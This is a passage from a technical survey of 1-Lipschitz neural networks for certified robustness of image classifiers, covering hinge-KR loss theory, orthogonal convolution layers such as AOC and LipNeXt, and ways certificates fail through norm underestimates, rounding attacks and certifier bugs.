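Serrurier and colleagues prove that for every λ > 0 some 1-Lipschitz function minimises the loss, provided that the inputs lie in a bounded set, as images with colour values between 0 and 1 do. If a 1-Lipschitz function is very large at one point of a bounded set, it is large everywhere on the set. One whole class then lies far on the wrong side, so the function has a higher loss than a KR solution, which has a smaller hinge penalty and at least as large a difference in means. The search can therefore be limited to 1-Lipschitz functions within a fixed bound, which form a compact set on which the loss attains its minimum. Without the hinge term no such bound exists,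 because adding any constant to a KR solution gives another KR solution.

Their result on gradients assumes that the optimal plan π has a density, so no single point carries positive mass. Some optimal function then has a gradient of length one almost everywhere because, as with the KR classifier, it solves a KR dual, here for the reweighted classes. A finite training set does not satisfy the assumption, but the argument still applies on the lines between paired points. This is a reason to build networks whose layers pass gradients back without shrinking them, since a network that can't have a slope of one can't represent the solution.

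The theorem on separated classes assumes that the classes are equally common and that any two pictures from opposite classes are more than 2ε apart. It applies to functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1/ε and a margin of 1. Multiplying every score by ε turns these into 1-Lipschitz functions with m = ε. Under these conditions, the optimal function has zero hinge loss, so it classifies every picture correctly with a certificate of at least m.

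A 1-Lipschitz function can give every positive picture a score of at least m and every negative picture a score of at most −m if and only if pictures from opposite classes are at least 2m apart. The distance is necessary because such scores differ by at least 2m, and a 1-Lipschitz function's scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the pictures. Conversely, when the classes are that far apart, the function that equals m on the positive pictures and −m on the negative ones is 1-Lipschitz on the data, and it extends to a 1-Lipschitz function on the whole space.

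However, Serrurier and colleagues state the result for every λ ≥ 0, and it can't hold for λ = 0, where the loss gives the KR classifier. It also fails for small positive λ. In the four-point example with m = 0.49, points from opposite classes are more than 2m apart, yet at λ = 0.5 the function t − 1.5 is optimal and has a 40% error rate. The proof assumes that the optimal plan uses no extra mass when every pair has a positive transport cost. But extra mass can offset its own cost by splitting a long move into shorter ones, as it does in the example. The same step in the proof would imply that, for any separated classes, some KR classifier has zero error, but the alternating points of Béthune and colleagues are a counterexample.

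A weaker statement is easy to prove for every λ > 0. Suppose that opposite pictures are at least 2m apart, and let H be the average hinge penalty of the optimal function. The function with scores of m and −m has no penalty, and its class means differ by 2m. The optimal function must do at least as well, and its own difference in means is at most the Wasserstein distance W, so

W − λH ≥ 2m, and therefore H ≤ (W − 2m)/λ.

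Every misclassified picture adds a penalty of at least m, so the error rate is at most (W − 2m)/(λm). In the four-point example with m = 0.5 and λ = 50, this bound is 1.6%, and the true error is zero. For a finite set of training pictures, the problem is a linear programme, and some finite λ removes the hinge loss completely. The required λ depends on the data, particularly on how unevenly the mass is spread.

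Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, restate the result with a looser condition. They claim perfect accuracy whenever m < 2ε, where ε is the smallest distance between the classes. In the four-point example ε is 1, so m = 1.5 meets this condition, yet the table shows an error of 40%. Zero hinge loss requires m ≤ ε/2. When m is between ε/2 and 2ε, the outcome depends on the data. In the example, m = 0.75 still gives no errors, and m = 1 gives ties.

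All these statements describe the best 1-Lipschitz function on the distribution that the loss averages over. A trained network may fall short of that function, and the statements don't cover its accuracy on new images. The network's certificates rely only on the bound on its slope, not on any of the theorems.

### More than two classes

For q classes, Serrurier and colleagues train q score functions, each of which is 1-Lipschitz and separates one class from all the others. The loss is the sum over classes k of

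E_not-k[f_k] − E_k[f_k] + λ E[(m − y_k f_k(x))₊],

where E_k averages over the pictures of class k, E_not-k averages over all the rest, and y_k is +1 for pictures of class k and −1 for the others. If the functions were trained independently, each would solve its own transport problem between one class and the rest. In practice they share all layers except the last.

This design becomes unbalanced as the number of classes grows. If the classes are equally common, p is 1/q in each two-class problem. The limit on the positive side of the transport problem is then 1 + λ/q, which also limits the whole plan because both sides must have the same total mass. At λ = 50, the plan can carry up to 6 times the original mass with ten classes, but only 1.05 times with a thousand. The hinge term can then change the plain Wasserstein plan only slightly, and that plain plan leads to errors.

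Serrurier and colleagues (2022) describe the same imbalance for a single picture. The hinge penalty has one term for the true class and q − 1 terms for the others, so the relative weight of the true class falls as q rises. They also note that training estimates the class averages from small batches, which may contain few or no examples of a given class when there are many classes. With a thousand equally common classes and batches of 512, the size they used for the photograph collection ImageNet, a given class is missing from about 60% of the batches. They add that the class averages make the loss depend on the batch size.

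Their replacement gives the wrong classes a total weight of one, however many there are. For a picture of class y, each wrong class k receives the softmax weight

σ_k = exp(α f_k) / Σ exp(α f_j), with the sum over all j ≠ y,

and the loss for that picture is

Σ σ_k f_k − f_y + λ[(m − f_y)₊ + Σ σ_k (m + f_k)₊],

with both sums over k ≠ y. The parameter α controls how strongly the weights favour the highest wrong score. When α is small, or early in training when all scores are close together, the weights are nearly equal and the loss resembles the original one with the classes rebalanced. When α is large, almost all the weight goes to the strongest rival. The part without the hinge then tends to the negative of the true class's score margin, which is the quantity that determines the certificate. The weights depend on the scores, so the derivation of the transport problem no longer applies as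 it stands.

On FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes, the original loss reached an accuracy of 72.2% and the softmax version, with α = 10, reached 88.6%. Both used λ = 10 and m = 0.5. An unconstrained network of the same size reached 88.5%. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of robustness, and they see the main benefit as a wider choice of trade-offs between the two. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they used λ = 500, α = 200 and a margin of only 0.05. Accuracy was 67%, or 70% with a network twice as large, compared with 75% for the unconstrained network.

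Another variant drops the separate one-against-all problems and applies the two-class loss to the score margin itself. Let R(x) be the true class's score minus the highest other score. The loss for one picture is then

−R(x) + λ (m − R(x))₊.

It is negative where the network is right by a wide enough margin, and only the highest wrong score affects it. If each score is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is R/2, so an image that just reaches the margin has a certified radius of m/2. A value of m chosen for the two-class loss therefore has to be doubled to aim for the same radius.

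The parameters also differ between the software libraries that the DEEL research project has published for these losses. In the TensorFlow library, the hinge weight is called alpha and is used exactly as λ is above. The multi-class loss there averages over the classes, with a default alpha of 10 and a margin of 1. In the newer PyTorch library, alpha ranges from 0 (the KR term alone) to 1 (the hinge term alone). If the KR and hinge terms have weights 1 − alpha and alpha, then λ = alpha/(1 − alpha), and the λ = 50 of the original experiments corresponds to an alpha of about 0.98. The PyTorch library also includes the softmax version, with a default alpha of 0.9, or λ = 9 under the same assumption.

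The margin m needs the same care because it is a distance between inputs, so it depends on how the colour values are scaled. Serrurier and colleagues set m = 18 to distinguish cats from dogs, using images whose colour values they had not scaled to between 0 and 1. They used m = 1 to classify 22 binary attributes of celebrity faces.

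## Building networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most one

The hinge-KR loss has a minimum only if something limits the slope of the network. If an unconstrained network classifies every training picture correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant c increases the difference between the classes' mean scores by the same factor, and the hinge penalty vanishes once c is large enough. The loss can therefore fall without limit, although no picture gets any further from the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also falls as the scores grow, but never below zero.

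A gradient penalty like the one in Wasserstein GANs discourages large gradients but does not guarantee a bound on the Lipschitz constant, so designers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz instead. This is hard to do without making the network's outputs vary so little that the certified radii are tiny.

### Gradient norm preservation

A 1-Lipschitz layer can still shrink most changes. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral norm of one because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but it halves the second. Ten such layers in a row also have a norm of one, but they shrink a change in the second coordinate by a factor of 1,024. If two classes differ only in that coordinate and lie 2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz function could give every image a certificate of 1. A network that begins with these ten layers can give a certificate of only about 0.001.

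The gradient shrinks in the same way. Backpropagation computes it by multiplying by the transpose of each layer's matrix in turn, and a transposed matrix of norm one can keep the gradient's length or reduce it, but not increase it. Since the best function for the hinge-KR loss has a gradient of length one almost everywhere, every layer has to preserve that length. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, call this property gradient norm preservation.

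They also prove that if a network has matrices of spectral norm at most one and a gradient of length one almost everywhere, one can replace each matrix with another whose singular values all equal one, without changing the function. A square matrix of this kind is orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so it only rotates or reflects. A non-square matrix is called orthogonal here if its rows or columns are perpendicular and have length one.

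### Spectral normalisation and Björck orthogonalisation

Spectral normalisation divides a matrix W by its largest singular value, which power iteration estimates. Power iteration starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Each pass strengthens the part of v that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ rises towards the largest singular value. A pass takes only two matrix-vector products. Stopping too early underestimates the singular value and leaves the layer with a Lipschitz constant slightly above one.

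Because the method divides everything by one number, singular values of 2, 1 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The bound holds, but the layer still shrinks most directions. Björck orthogonalisation raises the small singular values as well. In its simplest form, it repeats the step

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

For example, if W has rows (0.6, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.3), its columns are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 0.5, so WᵀW is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25. The factor in brackets is then diagonal with entries 1 and 1.375, and multiplying W by it gives the rows (0.6, −0.55) and (0.8, 0.4125). This leaves the first column unchanged and lengthens the second to 0.6875. Further steps bring this length to 0.869, 0.975 and 0.9991, and the matrix approaches the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

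Each step of Björck orthonormalisation turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. If σ starts between 0 and 1, it never exceeds 1, so stopping early leaves the layer 1-Lipschitz but not fully norm-preserving. Very small values grow by only about half at each step, so convergence can be slow. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps for each pass during training and 15 or more at the end. Each step multiplies whole matrices, so it takes far more computation than a pass of power iteration. Serrurier and colleagues first apply spectral normalisation to bring the singular values into the right range, then use Björck orthonormalisation.

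### Penalty, parameterisation or optimiser

Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where the constraint acts. It can be a penalty in the loss, such as the one in *Parseval Networks*:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With β and the learning rate both equal to ½, one gradient step on this penalty is exactly the Björck step above. But a few steps after each update, in competition with the classification loss, bring the matrix only close to orthogonality. The bound therefore isn't guaranteed.

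A parameterisation computes a layer's weight matrix as W = Φ(θ), where θ is an unconstrained matrix and Φ is a formula whose output always has a norm of at most one. Ordinary gradient descent can then train θ. Spectral normalisation and Björck both work this way when the network applies them on every pass. After training, one can usually compute W once and store it, so the finished network runs like any other. Most certified networks use this approach, and its main drawback is the extra computation needed to evaluate Φ throughout training.

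The optimiser can also enforce the constraint by starting from orthogonal matrices and moving only to other orthogonal matrices. LipNeXt, described below, takes this approach.

### ReLU, sorting and the absolute value

The activation functions between the matrices have to preserve the gradient too. ReLU passes the gradient through where its input is positive and blocks it where the input is negative. A plain stack of layers with ReLU therefore preserves the gradient everywhere only if every unit that affects the output is always positive, which makes the whole network linear. Anil and colleagues prove that preserving the gradient also forces the network to be linear with any other 1-Lipschitz activation that treats each number separately and never decreases.

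A ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most one cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Without that constraint, |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the matrix that turns x into the pair (x, −x) has a spectral norm of √2, and so does the row (1, 1) that adds the two results. Dividing both by √2 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore half the certified radius.

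Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin. To compute |x| with MaxMin, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin reorders this as (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) combines the two entries into |x|. Both layers' weight matrices have a norm of exactly one.

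Anil and colleagues tested the activations on pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1, where the best function is a cone of slope one. With 128 inputs and three layers, the ReLU network's estimate of the distance was 0.51 and the MaxMin network's was 0.87. With 512 inputs, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.72. Networks that sorted the whole layer reached 1.00 in both cases.

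They also estimated the distance between real handwritten digits and the output of a GAN. Any 1-Lipschitz function gives an estimate that is at most the true distance for the samples used, so a higher estimate is more accurate.

| | Spectral normalisation | Björck |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Changing only the activation or only the matrices raised the estimate by less than half, while changing both more than doubled it. A network trained with the KR term has the same objective, so it would lose class separation in the same way if its layers shrank the gradient.

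### What these networks can approximate

Some 1-Lipschitz networks can't represent |x| exactly, so it matters which 1-Lipschitz functions a given design can approximate. Anil and colleagues give a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem in which two conditions are enough for a class of 1-Lipschitz functions to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set as closely as one likes. The first is that the class contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. The second is that, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member takes those values at those points.

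MaxMin networks meet the first condition almost by definition, because a final MaxMin applied to two networks side by side returns the larger and the smaller of their outputs. The proof needs norms that don't grow when one matrix is stacked on another. For Euclidean inputs, each row of the first matrix must have length at most one, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices must sum to at most one. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses the row-length norm. Stacking two matrices of spectral norm one can produce a matrix of spectral norm √2, so the proof doesn't cover networks that limit the spectral norm of every layer, the kind most people train. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice.

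ReLU is also less limited than the theorem about plain stacks suggests. A residual layer adds a correction to its own input, and one 1-Lipschitz version, the convex potential layer, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The slope is −1 where ReLU is active and 1 where it isn't, so the layer doesn't shrink gradients in either case. In general, the layer's Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix that depends on the active units and has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

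Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. One of their variants needs a hidden width of only d + 3 for d inputs. A single output is enough for two classes, but Brau and colleagues know of no general result for functions with several outputs. This gap matters for networks whose whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz, but much less for those that constrain each score separately, because one could in principle build a separate network for each class.

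### Orthogonal convolutions

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small kernel of weights to every patch of the picture. Normalising the kernel doesn't bound the layer, because with a k × k kernel each input value can appear in k² patches, and the layer's constant can be up to k times the norm of the kernel. Dividing by k as well is safe, but it can shrink the signal far more than necessary. (Serrurier and colleagues divide by a slightly smaller factor, based on the average number of patches, which is not a strict bound.)

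A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix and orthogonalised. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, however, the matrix would have more than four billion entries, and orthogonalising it would generally not give a convolution with a small kernel. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that produce orthogonal or nearly orthogonal convolutions directly.

Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), from Li and colleagues, builds a large kernel from tiny ones. Its basic piece covers two neighbouring pixels and has the weights N and I − N, where N is a projection (N = N² = Nᵀ). This piece keeps one part of each pixel's channels in place and moves the rest by one pixel, so no length is lost. A k × k kernel combines k − 1 vertical pieces P, k − 1 horizontal pieces Q and one orthogonal matrix M:

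K = (Pₖ₋₁ ⊛ Qₖ₋₁) ⊛ … ⊛ (P₁ ⊛ Q₁) ⊛ M,

where ⊛ merges two kernels into one that has the same effect as applying both. BCOP has to orthogonalise 2k − 1 matrices at each training step, and it can't reach every orthogonal convolution.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) sets A = θ − θᵀ and uses the exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

If A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. When A is a convolution, each additional power of A in the series for exp(A) requires one more convolution. The original version of this method recomputes a truncated series for every image, even after training.

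The Cayley layer uses (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with the same A. It works on the Fourier transform of the picture, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix for each frequency. Training requires a matrix inverse for every frequency, and each picture needs a Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer. Block reflector layers work in the same domain, with the formula

I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This reflects the directions spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the directions orthogonal to them unchanged. The matrix θ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ would always give −I. The matrix to invert is therefore smaller than in the Cayley layer, but the layer still needs Fourier transforms.

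Two cheaper designs give up exact orthogonality. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) computes θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. This needs no iteration or inverse, and the norm is always at most one. When the columns of θ are perpendicular, as in the Björck example, the result is orthogonal at once, but otherwise some directions shrink. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming, puts a similar rescaling inside a residual layer:

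x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b).

It applies the kernel twice but avoids both the inverse and the power iteration that the convex potential layer needs for ‖W‖.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) compares the resources that several of these layers use in a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on batches of 128 images of 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives each figure as a multiple of the figure for ordinary convolutions. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) is the paper's own method.

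| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |

### Adaptive orthogonal convolution and Orthogonium

AOC extends BCOP to strided convolutions, which shrink the image by moving the kernel s pixels at a time, where s is the stride. Earlier methods mostly imitated this by moving each s × s block of pixels into extra channels and then applying an ordinary orthogonal convolution. That multiplies the number of input channels by s². Since the time for orthogonalising grows with the cube of the number of channels, it rises by a factor of s⁶, or 64 for a stride of 2.

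A simpler method flattens the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, then orthogonalises that matrix. The resulting layer generally needs an extra scaling factor to be 1-Lipschitz, and it isn't orthogonal. The AOC paper proves that the layer is orthogonal without this factor when the stride equals the kernel size, because each input value then belongs to exactly one patch.

AOC merges the two methods into one kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2, it uses ⊛ to combine a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel with a stride of 1, applied first, and a flattened 2 × 2 kernel with a stride of 2. The number of channels between them matters because if one kernel has orthonormal rows and the other has orthonormal columns, their product is generally not orthogonal. With c_in input channels, c_out output channels and a stride of s, setting this number to the larger of c_in and c_out/s² (rounded down)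 avoids the problem.

AOC works on the kernels rather than the images, so the time it adds to each training step hardly depends on the batch size. It made training 75% slower with batches of 128, but only 13% slower with batches of 512. A network with 2.3 million parameters that used these layers reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none of its certificates reached 36/255. Orthogonal layers therefore allow high accuracy but don't produce large margins on their own.

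*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library whose default convolution is AOC. The library also offers AOL, SLL and a revised SOC, which uses ⊛ to merge the terms of the exponential series into a single kernel once per update. This saves memory because training no longer stores an intermediate result for each term. Speed improves less because the merged kernel is larger and standard software runs small kernels more efficiently.

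The other parts of the network must also satisfy the bound. An ordinary residual connection, x + g(x), can have a constant of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonium replaces it with weighted averages such as αx + (1 − α)g(x), or applies g to half of the channels and leaves the other half unchanged. Batch normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which can stretch distances, so Orthogonium's version only subtracts the mean. The library's tests build the full matrix of a convolution for 8 × 8 images and check its singular values. Similar tests found an activation function in earlier published code with a constant of √2.

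### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid both parameterised matrices and convolutions, and train networks with one to two billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps each matrix X orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X, a basic step with learning rate η is

X ← X exp(−ηA), with A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX).

The exponential is orthogonal for the same reason as in SOC, so the product is orthogonal too. In two dimensions, the step rotates X by a small angle. SOC computes the exponential of a whole weight matrix, but here the exponent is only one small update, so Hu and colleagues can stop the power series after the squared term when the exponent's norm is below 0.05. They keep one or two more terms for norms up to 1 and compute the exponential exactly for larger norms.

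The truncation leaves a small error. In two dimensions, an exponent of norm 0.05 lengthens every vector by about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimiser computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X by UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also returns to an earlier X at regular intervals and applies half of the updates made since then. This imitates averaging the old and new matrices, because averaging them directly would break orthogonality. Dropping either measure reduced certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

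Brau and colleagues know of no way to take such steps directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt instead moves information between pixels by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel of an image whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign.

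The theorem requires the kernel to be small compared with the picture, a condition the paper omits. On a row of three pixels joined in a circle, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve all distances. The conclusion is correct for a small kernel because shifted copies of the kernel must be perpendicular to one another, and if only the last entry of one copy overlaps the first entry of another, the product of those two entries must be zero. LipNeXt's bound is unaffected, because shifts with wrapped edges always preserve distances.

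One block of the network computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is now the picture's features, M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, and S is the shift. The learned term p marks each pixel's position, and b is a bias. Adding either leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. The default S shifts a quarter of the channels, one-sixteenth in each direction. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.0% with this setting, 62.2% with no shift and 79.0% when every channel moved.

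The activation σ takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back then gives the larger and the smaller of a and b.

LipNeXt's main benefit is faster training. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet. BRONet, a network of block reflector layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains stably with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

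### Why ordinary attention is excluded

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but not attention, their core operation. Attention replaces each piece of the input, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights that depend on products between tokens. Because the tokens determine both the weights and the values being averaged, attention's slope has no upper limit.

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its tokens are unbounded. For example, suppose the tokens are three single numbers, x, a and −a, and the weights for the first token are proportional to exp(x · token). When x is zero, all three weights are equal and the first token's new value is zero. If x then changes slightly, the weights shift towards a or −a, and the new value changes (2a² + 1)/3 times as fast as x, which is 67 times for a = 10 and 6,667 times for a = 100. If the tokens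 are bounded, this rate is bounded too, but the bound grows with the square of their maximum size.

Some researchers have replaced the dot products in transformer attention with functions that have a bounded slope. One version uses the negative squared distance between transformed tokens, but its Lipschitz bound grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the transformer's normalisation and residual connections. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

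## How a Lipschitz certificate can be wrong

The proof behind a Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic and an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Common methods for estimating the constant give a number that is too small, nearly all programs round their results, and some contain bugs. Any of these errors can make the certified radius too large. Measuring the network's accuracy doesn't reveal them, because its predictions stay the same.

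### Estimating the spectral norm from below

Power iteration, the usual way to find the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W, returns the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for the last vector v it computed. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate is never too large and is usually too small. If W has singular values 1 and 0.9, and v starts with equal components in the two singular directions, the first estimate is 0.951. It rises to 0.990 after five passes and 0.9986 after ten.

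Dividing a layer by an estimate of its Lipschitz constant that is 1% too low leaves it with a constant of 1/0.99, and these errors multiply with depth. Twenty such layers can have a joint constant of 1/0.99²⁰ ≈ 1.22. If a program assumes a constant of one and reports a radius of 0.50, the proven radius is only 0.50/1.22 ≈ 0.41. The image may still be safe from perturbations of size between 0.41 and 0.50, but this is unproven.

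For dense layers, one step of Björck orthogonalisation corrects this error, because it turns any singular value between 0 and 2 into one of size at most 1. For example, 1.01 becomes 0.99985. The much smaller steps of a penalty like the one in *Parseval Networks* do not guarantee this bound. A step fifty times smaller reduces a singular value of 1.05 only to about 1.049.

### The constant for zero-padded convolutions

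Dividing a convolution's k × k kernel by k times its norm always gives a valid Lipschitz bound, but Serrurier and colleagues use a smaller factor than k. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a square image w pixels wide with a border of zeros, their factor is 3 − 2/w instead of 3. They acknowledge that the resulting bound can fail when the largest values lie near the centre of the image, but report that the factor "behaves very well empirically".

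A convolutional layer whose kernel has nine equal weights can exceed the Lipschitz bound of 1. On a 32 × 32 image, this layer still has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.015 after division by the proposed normalisation factor.

Their CIFAR-10 network has six convolutions, two each at widths of 32, 16 and 8. Replacing their factors with the strict ones multiplies the bound on the network's constant by 1.35, which reduces a claimed radius of 0.50 to a proven radius of 0.37. The real error is probably much smaller, since a single change to a picture is unlikely to be the worst case for all six layers. The radii for their convolutional networks are still estimates, not strict certificates. Their fully connected networks don't have this problem.

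A simple fix is to compute a true upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant after training and divide the scores by the product of these bounds. This doesn't move the decision boundaries, so accuracy stays the same and only the certified radii shrink.

### Gram iteration, a bound from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, compute such upper bounds by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose:

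G₁ = W, Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ.

Each step squares all the singular values. The method then takes the Frobenius norm of Gₜ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and undoes the squaring with a root. In terms of the singular values σᵢ of W, the result is

(Σ σᵢ^(2ᵗ))^(1/2ᵗ).

The sum includes the largest singular value and has no negative terms, so the result can't be less than the spectral norm, even if the iteration stops early. The largest term soon dominates the sum. For the matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001 over the next four steps.

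In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation, however, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. The program must also rescale the matrix at each step to prevent overflow, and the bound is valid only if the program undoes the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that Gram iteration can use any matrix norm with ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ in place of the Frobenius norm.

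For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the layer's matrix at each Fourier frequency. This assumes circular padding, in which the kernel wraps around the edges of the image, so the resulting bound may not hold for zero padding. For example, on a row of five pixels, a kernel with weights 1, −1 and 1 has a spectral norm of 2.62 with circular padding and 2.73 with zero padding.

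### Truncated series and low precision

Skew orthogonal convolution has to truncate the power series of a matrix exponential. In two dimensions, the full exponential is a rotation. For a rotation by one radian, stopping after the squared term gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 12%. Stopping after the fifth power reduces the excess to 0.09%. A sound certificate has to include this excess in the Lipschitz constant.

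Rounding the weights has a similar effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is an exact rotation, but the nearest bfloat16 numbers to 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.6015625 and 0.80078125, so the rounded matrix lengthens every vector by 0.16%. In a stack of 64 such layers, the Lipschitz constant would reach 1.105, which reduces a claimed radius of 0.50 to 0.45. This example is unfavourable because both magnitudes round up, whereas many of the errors cancel in a large matrix.

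Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16 and report its certified robust accuracy (CRA) without analysing rounding errors. They reset each matrix after every epoch, which removes the accumulated error but not the rounding in the reset itself or in later calculations. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. This doesn't show that LipNeXt's certificates are wrong. Upper bounds on the norms of the final stored matrices would show how much the weights contribute to the error.

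### Attacks that exploit rounding

Even with the correct Lipschitz constant, rounding may make the computed radius larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show that an attacker can find adversarial examples between the two radii. Their simplest target is a linear classifier, for which the exact distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then tries thousands of changes that differ from this one only in the last digits, looking for one that alters the prediction without exceeding the computed radius.

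The length of the change also has to be computed, and rounding can make the result too small. Jin and colleagues therefore count successes under both a lenient test, which uses the computed length, and a strict test, which uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true length. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at about 50% on the lenient test and 5% on the strict one. If the certificate were sound, the strict rate would be zero.

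They also trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On the lenient test, the attack succeeded on some pictures for 44 of the classifiers, with success rates of up to 23%. On the strict test, it succeeded for 11, with rates of up to 0.16%.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples and then ran a verifier on the radius at which each one lay. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 such radii for an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units. They applied only the lenient test to neural networks.

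Many of these violations are tiny. In one MNIST example, the radius is wrong in the thirteenth decimal place, which would hardly matter in practice. But subtracting a small constant from every radius would not always fix the problem, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with very large inputs for which the error reached about 1,000.

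The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The program then reports the lower bound on the radius. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded on either test.

Jin and colleagues did not attack 1-Lipschitz networks. When the boundary lies well beyond the certified radius, small rounding errors do not make the certificate wrong. The hinge-KR loss is designed to produce scores that equal the distance to the boundary. The closer training comes to this goal, the smaller the rounding error needed to make a certificate wrong.

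### Bugs in a published certifier

Ordinary programming errors can do far more damage than rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the reference code for GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). GloRo estimates a network's Lipschitz constant during training and later uses it to certify individual outputs.

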